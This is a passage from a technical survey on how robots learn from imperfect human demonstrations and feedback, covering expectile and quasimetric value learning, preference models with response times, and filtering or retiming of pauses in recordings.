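This is the 0.9 expectile. The 0.7 expectile is −75, and as τ approaches 1 the estimate approaches −60.

The result still depends on how common good recordings are. If nine in ten people pause, the 0.9 expectile is −85, no better than the plain average when half pause. A long pause also accounts for most of the frames, so when every frame is weighted equally, the 0.9 expectile lowers the estimate at the pause spot only from 84.5 steps to 71.6.

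In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) brought expectiles into this kind of learning. They wanted a policy that improves on the recorded behavior without estimating the value of actions nobody took, because such estimates are often far too high. They proved that as τ approaches 1, their estimate approaches the value of always taking the best action found in the data. High values of τ make training harder, so engineers choose τ by experiment.

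### Combining pieces of different recordings

Sometimes no single recording is good throughout. Suppose two people pass through the same midpoint of a task. The first takes 50 steps to reach it, then makes a detour and takes 100 more to finish. The second makes a detour before the midpoint, taking 100 steps to reach it and 50 more to finish. Both recordings last 150 steps, so the average and every expectile are also 150. But someone who combined the two good halves would need only 100.

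A learner can find this combination by *bootstrapping*. It adds the reward for the next step or few steps to its own current estimate for the state reached, instead of using the return from the rest of the recording. With τ = 0.9, the estimate at the midpoint becomes 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55 steps. The estimated total is then 105 steps with the quick first half and 155 with the slow one, so the estimate at the start is 0.9 × 105 + 0.1 × 155 = 110 steps.

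Bootstrapping also helps with the pause. Of the 52 frames at the pause spot, 50 precede another step of waiting and two precede leaving. Waiting uses up a step and leads back to the same state, so its target is always one step worse than the current estimate. Leaving has a target of 60 steps. If x is the estimated number of steps left, the two sides balance when

0.9 × 2 × (x − 60) = 0.1 × 50 × 1, so x = 62.8.

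Both components are necessary, since bootstrapping with τ = 0.5 gives 85. The better estimate also improves the labels that a policy learns from. When the learner compared the recorded times with the average, 24 steps of standing still had a positive advantage. When it compares the same times with 62.8, only two do.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested their method in six simulated mazes where a four-legged robot had to combine parts of poor recordings. Their method scored 63 on average, compared with 21 for a method that learned the value of the average recorded behavior and improved on that behavior once, and 17 for behavior cloning.

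A different approach is to learn shortest paths directly. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, train a network to give the distance d(s, g) from any state s to any goal g, measured in steps. The network's design guarantees that d is a *quasimetric*: the distance from a state to itself is zero, and going through an intermediate state is never shorter than the direct distance. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can differ between the two directions, as it does for a car on a steep hill. Training makes the distances as large as possible on average, subject to one rule:

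d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′.

Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects stop when the shortest chain is taut. Similarly, every recorded route, including routes pieced together from several recordings, puts an upper limit on the distance, and maximizing the distance raises it to the lowest of these limits, which is 100 steps in the two-halves example. A detour only adds a higher limit, so it doesn't change the result. A pause doesn't change it either, because it connects a state to itself.

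They prove that this recovers the true shortest distances if the recordings cover enough states and each action always has the same result. The approach has also helped on real robots. In *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) combined quasimetric distances with bootstrapping over several steps. They trained a robot arm on recordings of single tasks, such as putting a banana on a plate, then had it place up to four objects in a row. No recording showed such a sequence, but of the four methods tested, only theirs and one other ever completed the hardest tasks. In a simulated maze, replacing one of their method's constraints with an expectile loss made the results considerably worse.

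Both routes depend on recordings passing through the same states, and camera images almost never match exactly. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that value functions trained with expectiles could connect nearby recordings reasonably well, but that the policy often failed to find the action that would take the robot from one to the other. For quasimetric methods, *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) points out that the rule applies only to recorded steps, so the network has to extrapolate how distances change along other movements. Touching an object makes this harder because the true distance can jump on contact. On a simulated cube-handling task in *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two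 quasimetric methods succeeded 11% and 12% of the time, compared with 32% for the best alternative.

*NEEDLEWORK* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) therefore adds the missing actions to the training data. Its program, NEEDLE, looks for two recorded moments that could be connected by a short new series of actions, called a bridge, in place of a longer stretch. If the first moment has 110 steps left in its recording, the second has 59, and the bridge takes one step, the saving is 110 − (1 + 59) = 50 steps. One network proposes the actions, and another predicts whether they will reach the second moment and how soon. Both learn from short stretches of recordings, including recordings of failed attempts, which still show how to get from one moment to the next.

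On a real robot, policies trained with these bridges beat the best alternative's success rate by 24 percentage points at folding sweaters and 18 points at racking dishes, with 50 trials per policy on each task. The alternatives mostly failed by looping through an inefficient movement from the demonstrations, such as folding and unfolding a sleeve. In a simulated task where two arms move an object, success fell from 53.2% to 20.4% when the researchers added the same number of bridges without using the checking network.

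### Hesitation when a person takes over

Pauses are especially common when a person takes control from a robot that is about to fail. RECAP treats everything the person does during the takeover as a good example. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, does not make that assumption for humanoid robots, whose bodies and many-jointed hands are much harder to control than an arm with a gripper.

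In ROVE, the robot stops when a supervisor anticipates a problem. An operator in a motion-capture suit looks through a virtual-reality headset, copies the robot's pose as closely as possible and then takes over. The recording omits the wait before the handover, but operators still hesitate after taking over. Even skilled operators pull the robot's hand back, keep working from a bad position or spend time getting used to the pose. ROVE therefore divides each episode into three stages: the robot's own attempt (*rollout*), the operator's adjustment (*adaptation*), and the *recovery*, which begins once the operator is making steady progress.

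Each step subtracts 1 point and a failed attempt subtracts 500. ROVE also subtracts 500 at the end of the adaptation stage. If an operator needs 30 steps to adapt and 100 to finish the task, the value is about −630 at takeover and about −100 at the start of the recovery. The robot learns to assign low values both to its own near-failure and to the operator's fumbling.

ROVE then trains a value function with expectile regression at τ = 0.7, bootstrapping over 16 steps. The training data also include 180 videos per task of people doing the task themselves, half of which show failures. As in RECAP, the policy learns from actions labeled positive or negative, but an operator's action gets a positive label only if its advantage is in the top 30%.

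Over three cycles of attempts, takeovers and training, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. A policy that directly imitated all the takeovers often hesitated and did worse on both tasks than one trained only on the original demonstrations. This is the clearest evidence that hesitation during takeovers can do harm, because the takeovers came from the same episodes that ROVE learned from.

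The evidence that optimism itself helps is weaker. Each round added new recordings, which could have improved the policy under other methods too. ROVE had a higher average success rate than a version of RECAP, but the two differed in how they estimated values and in how they labeled the recovery stage. The direct comparison of optimistic and average values used a single recording, in which the optimistic estimate fell more clearly when the robot failed to erase the writing. The developers did not report how a policy trained on the average values would perform.

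The developers tested where to put the penalty, using a longer bootstrapping horizon of 50 steps. The whiteboard success rate was 65% with the penalty after adaptation and 50% with the penalty at takeover, but each rate comes from 20 trials, so the difference is only three successes and could be chance. In the example above, moving the penalty to the takeover raises the value of the operator's first awkward pose from −630 to about −130, because the episode ends well. Optimism makes this worse by favoring the good endings that follow hesitation. The developers recommend placing the boundary late if in doubt, because this loses only a few useful recovery actions. Like the retry marks that other methods use, the boundary supplies information that timestamps lack.

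### Luck and caution

An optimistic learner can overvalue a risky action when its good outcomes depend on luck. Suppose half of the operators folding shirts stop for 20 steps to check that the shirt is flat, and then always finish in 60 more steps, for a return of −80. The other half skip the check. Nine in ten of them finish in 60 steps, but the tenth ruins the fold and ends with a return of −560. Skipping the check has an average return of −110, which is worse than checking.

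If the learner applies a 0.9 expectile to all these returns together, it estimates a value of −68. Every check then has an advantage of −12, while every skipped check that happens to turn out well has an advantage of +8. A policy trained on these labels learns to skip the check.

Kostrikov and colleagues foresaw this problem and proposed averaging over luck before favoring the better choices. Their learner has a second network, the Q-function, which estimates the average return after each action. In the example, this is −80 for checking and −110 for skipping. The learner applies the expectile only to these two averages, which gives −83. Checking now has an advantage of +3 and skipping has −27.

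This works if the learner treats the whole check as one action. If it evaluates one step at a time, the shirt looks the same before and after each step of the check, so standing still appears only to waste a step. To value the check correctly, the learner needs some record that the operator has looked, such as a memory of earlier frames or of the operator's gaze. A NEEDLE bridge could also remove the check, because the robot can easily reach the state that follows it. None of the experiments described here measures what happens to pauses that demonstrators make out of caution.

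Researchers have instead studied luck in simulated mazes with teleporters, which send the robot to one of several places at random. Many recent methods leave out the Q-function. ROVE does so because its videos of people contain no robot actions. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) acknowledges that leaving it out makes estimates too optimistic when outcomes are random, but says that doing so works well in practice. The method in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the problem by leaving actions out only when valuing distant subgoals. In a teleporter maze, it lost less performance than a method that leaves them out throughout.

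Shortest-path methods are more vulnerable to luck, because they treat a single lucky teleport as a step that anyone can take. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a rule that the distance after an action must reflect an average over the places the action led to. The paper compares the resulting method with earlier ones in two teleporter mazes.

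| Method | Success in the first maze | Success in the second maze |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, as in the 2023 method | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Shortest paths, averaging over luck | 29.3% | 49.6% |
| Expectiles with a Q-function | 25.2% | 7.3% |
| Expectiles without a Q-function | 44.4% | 32.0% |

Averaging over luck clearly helped the shortest-path method. But the expectile method did better without the Q-function in both mazes, even though leaving it out should, in theory, make the method more likely to overestimate values because of lucky outcomes. Errors in learning the Q-function may have done more harm than this overestimation.

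In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) call a route a *path mirage* when it looks reliable because a few recordings got lucky on it. Their planner identifies states where the next few steps are hard to predict, checks everywhere the recordings went from there, and avoids a route if any of those outcomes is a dead end. They report the largest gains on long tasks with a lot of randomness. On one large maze without teleporters, their method succeeded 90% of the time, against 93% for the best earlier method. Because the rule is so strict, one recording that ended badly could rule out a route on which many others succeeded.

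### When everyone pauses

If every demonstrator stands still for 50 steps at the same place, every return from there is −110, and so is every expectile. Giving more weight to the better whole recordings cannot help, because none is better than the others.

Bootstrapping can still shorten the pause, but only by treating frames that look alike as the same state. With 50 waiting steps for each departure, the 0.9 expectile is 65.6 steps, and a shortest-path method gives 60. Shortening the pause is right if all the demonstrators were hesitating. If they were all waiting for a slow gripper and the camera doesn't show whether it has closed, the robot will learn to move off too early. If the camera shows the gripper closing, each frame is a different state, and the necessary wait remains in the estimate.

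An estimate of the best recorded behavior has even less to draw on when all the demonstrators take the same detour. Ren and colleagues found that NEEDLE added at most four percentage points on three simulated tasks with nearly optimal demonstrations, where there was little to recombine. Uniformly slow recordings could also give it little to recombine, even though there would be much more room for improvement. RECAP and ROVE add the robot's own attempts in each round, and these can include a faster example. But a robot that has learned from people who always pause will seldom try continuing without a pause.

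## What comparisons and response times add

If every demonstrator pauses at the same place, the recordings contain no better example to learn from. But people can often tell that a pause wasted time even if they have never seen the task done without it, so engineers also ask people to judge recorded behavior. A *rater* watches two short segments, usually of equal length, and picks the better one, even if both are poor. This is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers also use to train chatbots on people's choices between answers.

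To learn from these choices, a program needs a model of how raters make them. Let u₁ and u₂ be the scores that a rater gives the two segments. In the *Bradley-Terry model*,

P(rater picks segment 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u₁ − u₂))).

This is the noisy-rational model with only two options. If the two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An option that leads by 2.2 points has a 90% chance. The learner adjusts its reward function until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

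### Two ways to score a segment

Most methods score a segment by adding up the rewards in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose scoring it by its *regret* instead, which is how much worse the segment is than the best that was possible from its start. Write V* for the value of a state to someone who acts perfectly from then on. If each action always has the same result,

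regret = V*(start) − [rewards in the segment + V*(end)].

Raters who follow this model tend to pick the segment with less regret.

A pause affects the two scores very differently. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, so V* is minus the number of steps to the goal. In one ten-step segment, a robot advances from 30 steps from the goal to 20. In the other, it waits ten steps at a spot five steps from the goal.

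| | Robot that advances | Robot that waits |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | −10 | −10 |
| V* at the start | −30 | −5 |
| V* at the end | −20 | −5 |
| Regret | −30 − (−10 − 20) = 0 | −5 − (−10 − 5) = 10 |

Under summed reward the two segments tie, so raters should choose at random. Under regret they should nearly always pick the robot that advances.

Now suppose raters pick the advancing robot 90% of the time. A learner that assumes they compare summed reward can't explain this with an equal penalty for every step. It has to make the ten steps of waiting 2.2 points worse than the ten steps of walking. If its reward function depends only on location, the waiting spot gets an extra penalty of 0.22 points per step, and a robot trained on this reward may go out of its way to avoid the spot. The raters only objected to the delay, but the learner treats the place itself as unpleasant, whereas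 in inverse reinforcement learning a pause makes a place look attractive. A learner that assumes the raters compare regret can explain the same choices with an equal penalty everywhere.

Choices based on summed reward also make it hard to tell whether time matters. Adding 2 points to every step raises the scores of two ten-step segments by 20 each, so the predicted choice between them stays the same. A reward of −1 per step therefore fits the choices exactly as well as +1 per step, although with +1 the best plan is never to reach the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret are enough to recover a reward that leads to the right optimal policies, but that choices based on summed reward sometimes are not.

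Regret requires more of raters, who have to know what the robot could have done instead. If a slow gripper forces a robot to wait, the wait adds no regret, but a rater who doesn't know about the gripper will count it as wasted time. *SP3O* (2026) proposes an intermediate model that assumes only that raters understand what happens under the policy they are judging.

### What raters actually prefer

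Knox and colleagues tested both models on people who had learned a delivery game. A van lost money for most moves, gained $50 at its destination and lost $50 if it hit a sheep. After removing participants who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Because they had set the rewards, they could check how well each model predicted the choices.

The average log loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice the person made. Regret was therefore the better model, but neither predicted individual choices well. The game was deliberately hard to play perfectly, so participants often could not have known the exact regret.

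The researchers also used the choices to learn rewards. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did, although the regret model usually did slightly better. These results include a second batch of choices that the researchers collected specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, it produced worse driving than random moves.

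Assuming that raters judge by summed reward has nevertheless worked well in many applications. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. If raters actually judge by regret, a learner that assumes summed reward ends up estimating how much worse each action is than the best one available. In the waiting example, this is 0 for advancing and −1 for waiting. A robot that treats these numbers as rewards will still advance, and it will learn quickly because each number already reflects the action's future consequences.

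Two problems remain. A step toward the door scores 0 only while the door stays where it is, so the scores don't carry over to a new building as a true reward would. Estimation errors can also give some loop of actions a positive total, so that the robot can collect points forever by repeating it, or give every loop a negative total, so that the robot tries to finish even when it should keep going. Treating the scores as rewards, instead of simply taking the highest-scoring action, changed performance in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those 75, the loop totals correctly predicted which approach would do better. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of each task reduces the second problem but doesn't remove it.

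Another option is to change how raters judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways in the delivery game. They showed people each segment's regret or summed reward, taught them to calculate one of these scores, or changed the wording of the question. Both showing the scores and teaching people to calculate them brought choices closer to the intended model. Rewording the question had a clear effect only in some settings.

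Training may be hard to use in practice. People who had learned to judge by regret did not do so in a second game, possibly because they were tired, while people who had learned to add up rewards kept doing so. In the original game, choices from people trained to add up rewards matched the learner's assumption more closely but led to comparatively poor learned rewards. Training people to add up rewards would also be counterproductive for removing hesitation, because it teaches raters to score a pause the same as progress.

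Raters also respond to things that neither score includes. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robot-learning study with five volunteers, most preferred the lower-scoring segment when the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect, even though the screen displayed each segment's total reward. An operator who stops to check that a shirt is flat might also look clumsy, even if the check improves the result. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished segment by imagining how it will continue. A rater who expects the waiting robot to move at any moment might therefore prefer it to one that is still 20 steps away.

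### How far to trust each kind of feedback

Someone who struggles to steer a robot arm may find it easy to say which of two attempts was better. A learner that uses both demonstrations and comparisons needs an estimate of how reliable each is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fit a separate rationality parameter, β, for each type of feedback, including demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They first ask people to pursue a reward that has been given to the learner, then choose the β for each type that makes the observed responses most probable.

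In simulations with noisy people, this worked much better than setting β to 1 for everything, and almost as well as knowing the true values. Overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks an option worth 2 points less than the best. Under the true reward, the probability of this choice is at most exp(−2β), which is 14% if β is 1 and 0.005% if β is 5. A learner that assumes β is 5 will therefore almost rule out the true reward after one such mistake, whereas a learner that assumes too low a value mainly takes longer to become confident.

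Ghosal and colleagues also found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when people's choices are very noisy, even if β is the same for both. A person giving a demonstration chooses among a huge number of paths, many of which reveal little about the reward. When asking for a comparison, the learner can pick two paths that would reveal a lot.

They then tested the method on seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately hard to handle. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations and did not worsen what it inferred from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request.

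This calibration is less useful for pauses unrelated to the reward. Suppose a slow gripper makes everyone stand still on 20% of ticks, and the calibration task has a penalty of 1 point per tick. The corridor formula then gives β = ln 4, or 1.39. In the real task, a demonstrator who loses 5 points per tick still waits on 20% of ticks, so the learner infers a penalty of 1 point, the same as in the calibration task. The low β still reduces the influence of the demonstrations, so comparisons count for more. Ghosal and colleagues found a similar limit in simulations of people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, where fitting β did no better than the default.

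### How long a choice takes

Raters' hesitation can also be useful evidence. People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem about equally good. If the same is true of a demonstrator who stops at the fork in the corridor before choosing room A, the pause may suggest that the rooms are close in value. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would instead treat it as a sign that the demonstrator likes being at the fork. But a recording rarely shows when someone began to decide or which options they were considering, while software that asks a rater to compare two segments has both pieces of information.

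The *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists often use for choices of this kind, describes a decision as a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. The evidence starts at zero, and after t seconds it is

E(t) = v t + B(t).

Here v is the difference in value between the two options, and B is random noise that averages zero. The person picks option 1 when E reaches a and option 2 when it reaches −a. A cautious person has a larger a, so they decide more slowly but more consistently.

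This leads to a simple estimate of how strong a preference is. Code the choice as c = +1 for option 1 and c = −1 for option 2, so the evidence at the moment of decision is a × c. The noise still averages zero at that moment, so the average evidence must also equal v times the average decision time. Setting the two equal gives a × (mean choice) = v × (mean decision time), or

v / a = mean choice / mean decision time.

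Without the times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry, with a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)) for option 1.

Response times help most when the choice is easy. With a = 1, a person picks the better option 98.2% of the time if v is 2 and 99.97% of the time if v is 4. It would take many answers to tell these two cases apart from the choices alone. But the average decision time falls from 0.48 seconds to 0.25, so the stronger preference is much easier to detect when times are recorded too.

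Response times can also distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half the raters prefer option 1 by 2 points and half prefer option 2 by 2 points, the votes split evenly, as they would if every rater were indifferent. But the divided raters take 0.48 seconds on average, while indifferent raters take one second. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to learn from this kind of pooled data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't always adapt to a new kind of person from choices alone, and shows that adding response times removes this limitation.

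### Gains in simulation

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the estimate to find a person's favorite among many options within a limited total time. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated that participant's answers to new questions. In all three datasets, using response times as well as choices made the learner less likely to pick the wrong favorite. Response times added little when preferences were weak, but they didn't make the results worse.

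Part of a response time is spent seeing and understanding the options, which psychologists call *non-decision time*. Li and colleagues found that ignoring it made almost no difference. This is reassuring for finding a favorite, which depends only on the order of the options, but less so for learning a reward. Adding 0.3 seconds to every answer in the earlier example would make a preference of 4 look only about 1.5 times as strong as a preference of 2.

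The estimate also needs an average time for each question, and in most large datasets each question appears only a few times. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, therefore train one model to predict the average time t for any pair of options, and another to make a rough first guess r₀ at the difference in reward. They then choose the final difference r to minimize the average of

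[c − (T − t) r₀ − r t]²,

where T is the recorded time. The middle term largely cancels small errors in t and r₀, so they have little effect on r.

For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of a choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows much more slowly. Their method also estimated rewards more accurately than a choice-only method in a test on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. In that test, however, the true rewards came from an existing scoring model, and the drift-diffusion model generated every choice and response time. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends estimation from response times to other models of how people decide.

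These results show that response times are valuable if people behave as the model assumes. Simulated raters are never interrupted, however, and Li and colleagues warn that response times may be unreliable when people work online and their attention varies.

### One interruption in ten answers

Suppose ten raters compare the same two segments, nine of them prefer the first, and each takes 1 second. The mean choice is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, and dividing it by the mean time of 1 second gives an estimated strength of 0.8. If one rater takes a call and answers after 60 seconds, the mean time rises to 6.9 seconds and the estimate falls to 0.12, about a seventh of its earlier value, even though all ten choices are the same.

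Sawarni and colleagues' method could do even worse on this pair alone. If the predicted time is 1 second and the first guess is 0.8, the best fit is 0.8 − 5.9 × 0.8, or −3.9, which reverses the preference. In practice, other similar pairs would dilute the error. They also describe a version that limits how much any single time can count, and they note that real response times always have an upper bound. A bound of an hour would not help here, but a limit of 3 seconds would bring the estimate back to 0.64.

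Careless, fast responses cause the opposite error. If ten bored raters click at random after 0.2 seconds, they will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. A 7–3 split gives an estimated preference of 0.4/0.2 = 2.0, far stronger than the real preference in the first example. *The Dynamics of Functional Brain Networks* (2015) cites earlier evidence that the simplified drift-diffusion model used in these methods performs poorly when the data include fast guesses or attention lapses.

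Several simple corrections reduce the effect of the phone call.

| Treatment of the ten times | Typical time (seconds) | Estimated strength |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.9 | 0.12 |
| Count anything longer than 3 seconds as 3 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| Use the median | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Discard answers that took over 3 seconds | 1.0 | 0.78 or 1.00 |

The last row has two values because the result depends on whether the interrupted rater agreed with the majority. The formula requires the mean, even though the median looks ideal in this example. Real decision times vary, and a few slow decisions raise the mean. When a preference is weak, the median time in the drift-diffusion model is about a quarter below the mean, so using the median makes the estimate about a third too high.

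Response-time cutoffs also have to suit the task. According to *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024), researchers commonly discard response times below 0.1 or 0.2 seconds and above 2.5 or 3 seconds. Those limits may be sensible for judging a flash of light, but a rater who compares two long chatbot answers in under 3 seconds probably hasn't read them.

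*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids cutoffs by using only the order of the response times. It sorts each rater's answers from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to the faster ones. An interrupted answer comes last, whether the interruption took one minute or ten. It still looks like that rater's weakest preference, but it doesn't change the order of the other answers. Comparing times only within one person also prevents a slow reader from looking indifferent to everything.

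In simulations, this method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data. It was less successful with real response times. In MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared chatbot answers, Kaufmann and colleagues found that response times were not a useful sign of how strong a preference was. This may be because the raters also had to explain their choices and rate several qualities, which took extra time. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a better guide. A version of the method that used agreement scored 3.0 percentage points higher than the Bradley-Terry model on a separate test of reward models.

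Response times might be more useful if models accounted for the time people spend on things other than deciding. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat this non-decision time as constant for images, but that it may vary with the content for text. If a model ignored that variation, long answers would seem to produce weak preferences just because they take longer to read. Li and colleagues suggest tracking raters' eyes to identify answers they gave while looking elsewhere. A designer could also model lapses as a separate process, as in the corridor example, but would again need outside evidence about how often they happen.

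Some slow answers may not reflect a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In data on how harmful people found various prompts, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The drift-diffusion model assumes that a difference in value exists before the rater starts thinking. If the rater is instead forming an opinion for the first time, a long pause may show only that the question was new to them.

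## Cutting, retiming, ranking and weighting recordings

Comparisons take raters' time, and most robot recordings come without them. Engineers therefore often delete frames from the recordings, change their timing, or give some recordings more weight than others. Deleting idle frames requires little more than a definition of standing still, while the most complex methods estimate what each demonstrator wanted and how reliably they pursued it.

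### Cutting out idle frames

Pauses are especially harmful to a policy that chooses actions from the current observation alone, because it has no record of how long it has been standing still. For example, a policy that takes the demonstrator's most common action in each position would stop at the pause spot in the corridor and never leave.

*MoMaGen* (2025) generates training data for two-armed robots. Its operators found it hard to judge depth in a simulator and hesitated before each grasp. One of its policies sees only the current state and another only the last two steps, so the cleaning program discards any five-step stretch over which every joint position changes by less than 0.001.

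Physical Intelligence's public training code, openpi, filters DROID, a collection of about 75,000 robot recordings, in a similar way. According to its guide, *Training on DROID*, the code skips any time step after which the next chunk of actions would be largely idle. This stops the policy from getting stuck on stationary actions, according to a comment in the code. The guide attributes the idle time partly to the virtual-reality controls, which a robot acting alone doesn't use. It reports that filtering significantly improves performance, but gives no figures.

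*Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* reports that 84.9% of a policy's failures on nine simulated two-armed tasks included idling. The researchers removed small actions from the training data and made the robot carry out 40 planned steps before looking again, instead of 20. Idling then appeared in only 3.5% of failures, but success often fell, even after extensive tuning. They suspect that the filter removed small movements needed for precision. The longer plans may also have lowered success, since a robot that looks less often reacts more slowly.

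A stricter definition of stillness preserves fine movements. *SCAP* (2026) counts a step as idle only if every joint moves by less than 0.0001 radians and the gripper's opening changes by less than 0.1 millimeters, so slow alignment and gripper closing are kept. But the rule has no minimum duration and makes no exception for pauses around a grasp or release, so it deletes even a brief stop to let an object settle.

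A filter based only on the robot's joints cannot detect that the operator is waiting for something else to move. If a drawer closes and the operator waits for it to reopen, the filter deletes the recording of the wait, which leaves the robot with no example of what to do in front of a closed drawer.

Operators know why they pause, so one solution is to instruct them before recording. *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (2026) told operators to keep moving unless something dynamic was happening, such as a wire dropping. It also limited most demonstrations to 20 seconds.

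Another solution is to keep the pauses in the data and deal with idling when the robot runs. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* does this by moving a stuck robot's arms part of the way back toward their starting position. This raised the success rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points in simulation, and by 15 to 35 points when a real robot hand inserted two kinds of connector. The training data for the real hand contained no pauses, so filtering could not have prevented its idling.

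Idle filters also keep failed movements, since a gripper that closes on empty air is still moving. *SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) looks for a lack of progress instead. Its network takes the first and last frames of a two-second clip and predicts how many seconds separate them. The clip's score is 2 minus the prediction, so a high score indicates little progress. If the robot misses an object and returns to where it started, the two frames look alike, the prediction is close to zero and the score is high.

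Zhang and colleagues turn the clip scores into a score for each frame, average it with the mean for the whole recording, and remove the frames with the highest results. The averaging makes a slow operator's useful movements more likely to be removed too. A second filter removes near-duplicate clips, and together the two filters improved performance by an average of 15.4% across several benchmarks. The method should catch a pause even if every demonstrator made it, because two identical frames usually come from moments close together. For the same reason, it is likely to delete a necessary wait during which nothing visible changes.

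### Giving recordings a new clock

Deleting frames removes pauses but leaves slow movements slow. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the path of each recording and replaces its timing. It uses DROID's remote-controlled demonstrations and faster ones in which people moved a gripper directly by hand.

Their network divides each path into two-centimeter intervals. It predicts a range of likely speeds for each interval from the shape of the path, the camera images, the instruction and a label for the kind of demonstration. To retime a remote-controlled recording, the program uses the network to predict how fast someone with a handheld gripper would have followed the same path, then sets the new timing from the median predicted speeds.

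This clock advances only with distance covered, so a pause in the remote-controlled recording takes no time on it. However, the speeds that the network learns do include pauses. Suppose a hand normally covers an interval at 100 millimeters per second, which takes 0.2 seconds. If the person also stops for a second, the interval takes 1.2 seconds, and the average speed falls to 17 millimeters per second. If most of the faster demonstrators stop at the same point, the median speed there is low and the robot slows down. The robot therefore keeps deliberate slowness that the faster group shares, but it moves slowly instead of stopping.

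Retiming sped up movement by 1.57 times near grasps and releases, but by only 1.28 times in transit. Most earlier methods speed up transit more, because they treat slowness near an object as a sign that the task requires precision. Moon and colleagues found that people using handheld grippers slowed down less at these points than people using remote controls, so the controls caused much of the slowness.

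In simulation, the retimed policy succeeded more often than one that had learned the original timing and was then run faster. On 120 tasks, the retimed policy succeeded 57.7% of the time at twice the original speed, and the sped-up policy succeeded 53.3% of the time at 1.9 times. At about 2.4 times the original speed, the rates were 60.8% and 53.0%. The original policy succeeded only 46.2% of the time at normal speed, partly because each task had a time limit.

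Training on only the fastest recordings worked badly. In simulation, the selected recordings were 1.5 times as fast as the full set, but the policy trained on them ran only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on everything. In a real cup-stacking task, a policy trained on the shortest quarter of the recordings succeeded in 9 of 30 trials. A policy trained on all the recordings, retimed to match the pace of that quarter, succeeded in 29.

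*RePace* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) retimes recordings without needing a faster group. It cuts each recording into short windows, and a language model chooses whether to play each window at normal, 1.5 times or double speed. The model receives descriptions of the scene and the movement, along with measurements of how each speed would change the training data. For example, a higher speed might save only one step but skip the frame in which the gripper changes direction.

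The model defaults to the highest speed and slows down only where the extra detail matters. It processes all the windows together, so it can use a grasp in one window to interpret a small sideways movement in the window before. Fixed rules also limit the speedup while the fingers are moving and prevent merging steps across a command to open or close the gripper. Where space was tight, the full method kept more steps than a version without the scene descriptions. But because the highest speed is twice the original, a 50-step pause still takes at least 25 steps.

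Both methods made real robots much faster.

| Task and method | Original timing | New timing |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups, speed prior | 29 of 30, 6.02 s | 29 of 30, 3.50 s |
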